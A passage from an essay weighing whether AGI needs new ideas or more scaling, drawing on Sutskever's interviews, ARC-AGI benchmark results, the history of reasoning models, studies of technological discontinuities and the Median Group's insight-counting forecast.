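Byrnes's low estimate of how much core learning algorithms have improved since the Transformer fits the view that new ideas are still needed. If he is right, the industry has spent most of its effort improving one method, and its progress is little evidence of how soon somebody will find a different one.

### Sutskever on the return to research

Ilya Sutskever's opinion carries particular weight because he helped make scaling work as a cofounder and chief scientist of OpenAI. Now head of Safe Superintelligence, he told Patel in November 2025, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Scaling gave companies a low-risk way to invest because they knew more data and compute would produce a better model. But pretraining data is finite, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

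Sutskever argues that new ideas are needed mainly because models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Current models are like the first student, but with even more practice. Companies also choose what their models practise, and Sutskever suspects they take inspiration from the benchmarks they want to look good on.

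People may learn so efficiently because evolution built in useful knowledge. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, and he answers LeCun's driving example by saying that a five-year-old already recognises cars well enough to drive. But our ancestors did no algebra or programming, and people still learn both from few examples. He infers that humans have a better general method of learning than AI models do.

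The inference is plausible but incomplete. Sutskever says neurons may compute more than researchers think, in which case part of the gap would come from a shortage of compute. Beniaguev's results on single neurons do not rule this out. A person learning to program also has language, years of schooling and a teacher, so the 100 hours are only part of their training.

Sutskever expects value functions, which estimate partway through a task whether it is going well, to make reinforcement learning more efficient. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows at once that something went wrong and can learn from it without finishing the game. But he says developers could get the same results without value functions, more slowly. By that description, value functions save compute and clearly aren't the missing idea. He declined to describe the deeper principle he has in mind, so nobody outside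 his company can judge it.

In an interview, Ilya Sutskever said he expected current methods to go some distance and then "peter out", and estimated that a system that learns as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away. Three days later, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that something important would still be missing. Rapid progress since then is therefore consistent with his clarified position. A fair test of his view has to measure how well a system learns something unfamiliar.

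### Tests designed to resist scale

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, designed such a test in 2019. He argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence when developers can produce that skill with unlimited training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns tasks it has not prepared for. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

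ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, puts the system into small games without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports these scores.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
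| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3, preview version | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | The same, with 172 times the compute | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Best reasoning models | Under 10% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
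| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |

Until late 2024, the first test seemed to be good evidence that an idea was missing, because four years of building much larger language models had raised the score by only five points. Then OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, passed 75%. Chollet concluded that more compute could not have got GPT-4 to this result, and that it had taken new ideas. OpenAI had trained that version of o3 on most of the public practice puzzles, so the comparison with earlier models was not entirely fair.

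The rise on ARC-AGI-3 is faster still and harder to interpret. Three models from two companies produced it, and each had its own training data, methods and budget, most of which are secret. Measuring what compute contributed would require varying the compute while keeping the method fixed.

Two pairs of results in the table come closer to a controlled comparison. With o3, using 172 times the compute cut the failure rate from 24.3% to 12.5%. The same Astra model was tested with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what it keeps in context. The provider's harness, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed, removed almost every remaining failure on the same day. The foundation treats the standard harness as the like-for-like measure. In these two cases, changing the software helped more than a large increase in compute, although the provider's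 harness may also have let the model use more compute.

The rise disproves any claim that systems of this kind cannot learn unfamiliar games, but it doesn't show that scale was responsible. Anthropic and OpenAI both made large gains within months, and neither announced a new principle of learning, which suggests the gains came from engineering. Yet nobody seems to have published a schedule for them. Developers could also study the public games after March and train on similar ones, as Sutskever suspects they do with other tests. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

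### Whether reasoning models were an insight

Reasoning models are the hardest case to classify, because they changed the trend but used familiar techniques. The reinforcement learning that produces them gives one grade to a whole attempt, which may run to thousands of steps, then makes every step more likely if the attempt succeeded and less likely if it failed. OpenAI previewed the first prominent example, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

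Their effect on the trend is fairly well established. In April 2026, Epoch AI found a jump followed by faster progress on three of four measures. It had fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data and checked how well each predicted the following six months. The broad result held under four ways of selecting the data.

A new idea might produce a jump in benchmark scores followed by faster improvement, but steadily growing inputs would not obviously do so. A forecaster who extended the benchmark trend of early 2024 would have missed the change. A jump in spending did not cause the change either. Sutskever told Patel that the work behind o1 was arguably not very compute-heavy, and compared it with AlexNet, which needed two graphics chips, and the Transformer, whose experiments used no more than 64.

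The first argument for engineering is that the ingredients were old. Reinforcement learning dates back decades. Google researchers showed in 2022 that language models do better when they write out their steps, and in the same year a method called STaR trained a model on its own explanations, keeping those that led to correct answers. In July 2020, Cotra had already suggested rewarding code that passes its tests. One thing that had changed by 2024 was the quality of the pretrained models. A model that never solves a problem has no successful attempts to learn from, so the method could not work until scale had made models good enough to solve some problems.

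Several other groups also produced reasoning models within months of o1. Google released one in December 2024, and Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, described one on the same day as DeepSeek's R1. These were not fully independent discoveries, because o1 had already shown that the approach worked. Sutskever makes the same point about future breakthroughs. Rivals may not know how a new system works, but they learn something from seeing that it is possible. STaR is better evidence of independent discovery, since it came two years before o1.

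Someone in 2020 could have listed the method behind reasoning models as worth trying once models were good enough, but could not have predicted the year or the size of the gain. The evidence of parallel work makes reasoning models look more like engineering than like Deutsch's missing theory. Even so, a forecaster who relied only on inputs would have been wrong, because an unscheduled piece of engineering changed the rate of progress.

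In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses this history against people who take comfort in the need for a new paradigm. He asks how big a new paradigm AGI would need. His landmarks include neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the Transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. If the missing idea is about as big as the last one, it could arrive soon.

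The shrinking gaps of seven, five and two years are weak evidence for this, because people remember recent steps in more detail and because feedback training for chatbots is a smaller change than deep learning. But Alexander's argument does not depend on the gaps shrinking, only on the missing idea being of an ordinary size, which Byrnes and Deutsch deny.

### How often technologies jump

If insights matter, the history of technology should contain sudden jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for them. The researchers chose 38 trends, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and compared each new record with the previous rate of progress. Suppose a quantity stands at 600 and grows by two units a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which counts as a discontinuity of 95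 years.

They found 88 jumps of more than ten years, including 39 of more than a century, but many were in trends too irregular to extrapolate. Only ten events produced a jump of more than a century that clearly broke from the earlier trend, and 32% of the trends contained such a jump. The researchers treat their figures as a loose upper bound because they deliberately picked trends likely to contain jumps. A separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, classed 12 of 50 technologies as having big discontinuities. Its author supposed, for comparison, that a third of those would meet the stricter standard, which would make the share 8%.

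How rare jumps are depends on whether they are counted per year or per new record. The trends averaged 0.001 large, clear discontinuities a year, which gives a trend about a 2% chance of having one over two decades. But 1.4% of new data points were such jumps, so a trend with 30 new records would have about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one, if the chances are independent. AI benchmarks produce new records quickly, so the rate per record may be more relevant.

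*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes what led to the ten events. The last column below answers the question about scheduling for six of them. The answer for missiles follows Grace's own argument, and the others are judgements based on her accounts.

| Event | Jump in years | What produced it | Could someone have scheduled it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | About 400 | One engineer's ambition, and money | Yes, given a sponsor |
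| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | 2,085 | A known technology over a longer distance | Roughly |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | 351 | Aircraft range passed a threshold | Roughly |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | About 7,000 | New physics and huge investment | Not before the discovery of fission |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | About 500 | Rocket range passed a threshold | Yes, from rocket trends |
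| Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | 140 | An unexpected class of materials | No |

A jump is therefore a poor sign of insight. Several of these jumps came from money, or from steady progress that became useful when it crossed a threshold. Grace notes that anyone who watched rocket speeds rise could have forecast the leap in weapon delivery. The superconductor is different, because accepted theory seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. It also raised the later rate of progress from 0.41 kelvin a year to 5.7, much as reasoning models changed the rate of AI progress.

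A trend can also look smooth when important ideas contributed to it. AI Impacts found no jump equal to even ten years' worth of earlier progress in image recognition when AlexNet appeared, although it had only two years of earlier competition results to compare. It also found no such jump in chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in American deaths from syphilis after penicillin was introduced. A smooth record in AI is thus compatible with several important insights, so the study's low count of jumps supports the grind argument less than it first appears to.

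### Counting insights to get a date

The Median Group, a small research organisation, tried to forecast AGI directly from insights. In 2018 it compiled a list of the major technical insights behind AI, including precursors from as far back as Han dynasty China. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* says the model assumes that AI advances through insights that improve capability "without increase in resources expended". This is close to the idea of algorithmic progress and has the same problem. If the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, nobody can cleanly separate the contribution of the insight from that of the resources.

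According to Epoch AI, the model produces dates by counting discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM, fitting a straight line to their number since 1945, and projecting that rate forward. Users can enter their own guess at the fraction of necessary insights already found. Otherwise the model uses a Pareto distribution, which gives substantial probability to most of those insights still being missing.

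In a simplified version, people have found n insights without reaching AGI. Under a Pareto distribution, the chance that they will need more than N in total is (n/N)^α, where a small α means that very large totals are plausible. If insights arrive at a constant rate from 1945 onward, people would have 75 years' worth when the forecast starts in 2020 and 155 years' worth by 2100. The chance of having AGI by 2100 is then 1 − (75/155)^α.

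| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified version, α = 0.22 | 3% | 7% | 15% | About 3700 |
| Simplified version, α = 1 | 12% | 29% | 52% | 2095 |
| Epoch AI's summary of the Median Group model | 4% | 8% | 15% | After 3000 |

The value 0.22 is chosen here to resemble the published result, some of whose figures Epoch AI had to interpolate. With α at 1, the same history of discoveries gives a median date sixteen centuries earlier. The date therefore depends very little on the list of insights and almost entirely on the assumption about how many are missing, which is the point in dispute.

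The assumption that discoveries come at a constant rate is also doubtful. They could slow down as researchers use up the easy ones, or speed up as more people and machines join the search. Epoch AI's staff gave the model an average weight of only 3% among the five models they compared. Sutskever thinks an idea is missing but expects it within 5 to 20 years, so someone can believe new ideas are needed without accepting the Median Group's dates.

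### Where the predictions differ

Those dates overlap with many compute-based forecasts, so the year AGI arrives may not settle the argument. How it arrives would be better evidence. Someone who thinks existing methods are enough should expect capability to depend on the leading companies' budgets, and progress to slow if growth in compute slows. Byrnes expects a different method that might need little hardware, so a small group could overtake companies with far more chips, which the scaling view gives no reason to predict.

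They also disagree about learning from few examples. If scale is enough, larger models should need steadily less practice to learn an unfamiliar skill, even one with no automatic grader. Sutskever's view implies that the gap in learning from few examples will persist while scores on practised tasks keep rising. WeirdML is the one measure on which progress did not speed up, which is weak evidence for his view.

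Scores on a new test are more informative here on the day of its release than six months later, when developers have had a chance to optimize for it. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 both started below 10%, which is consistent with the insight view, but this was partly because the designers had looked for tasks that current models fail. A better comparison would use new, secret tasks every year, written by the same method each time. Without a new kind of training, the scaling view predicts that first-day scores on those tasks will climb towards human level, while the insight view predicts that they will level off below it.

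The early 2030s should provide another test, because by then the easily available text will probably have run out and growth in training compute may have slowed. If AI systems still cannot carry out AI research without people, the premise that existing methods are enough will be much harder to defend. If larger budgets and ordinary refinements have made them able to, Sutskever's missing principle was not necessary for that work, though it may still add something later.
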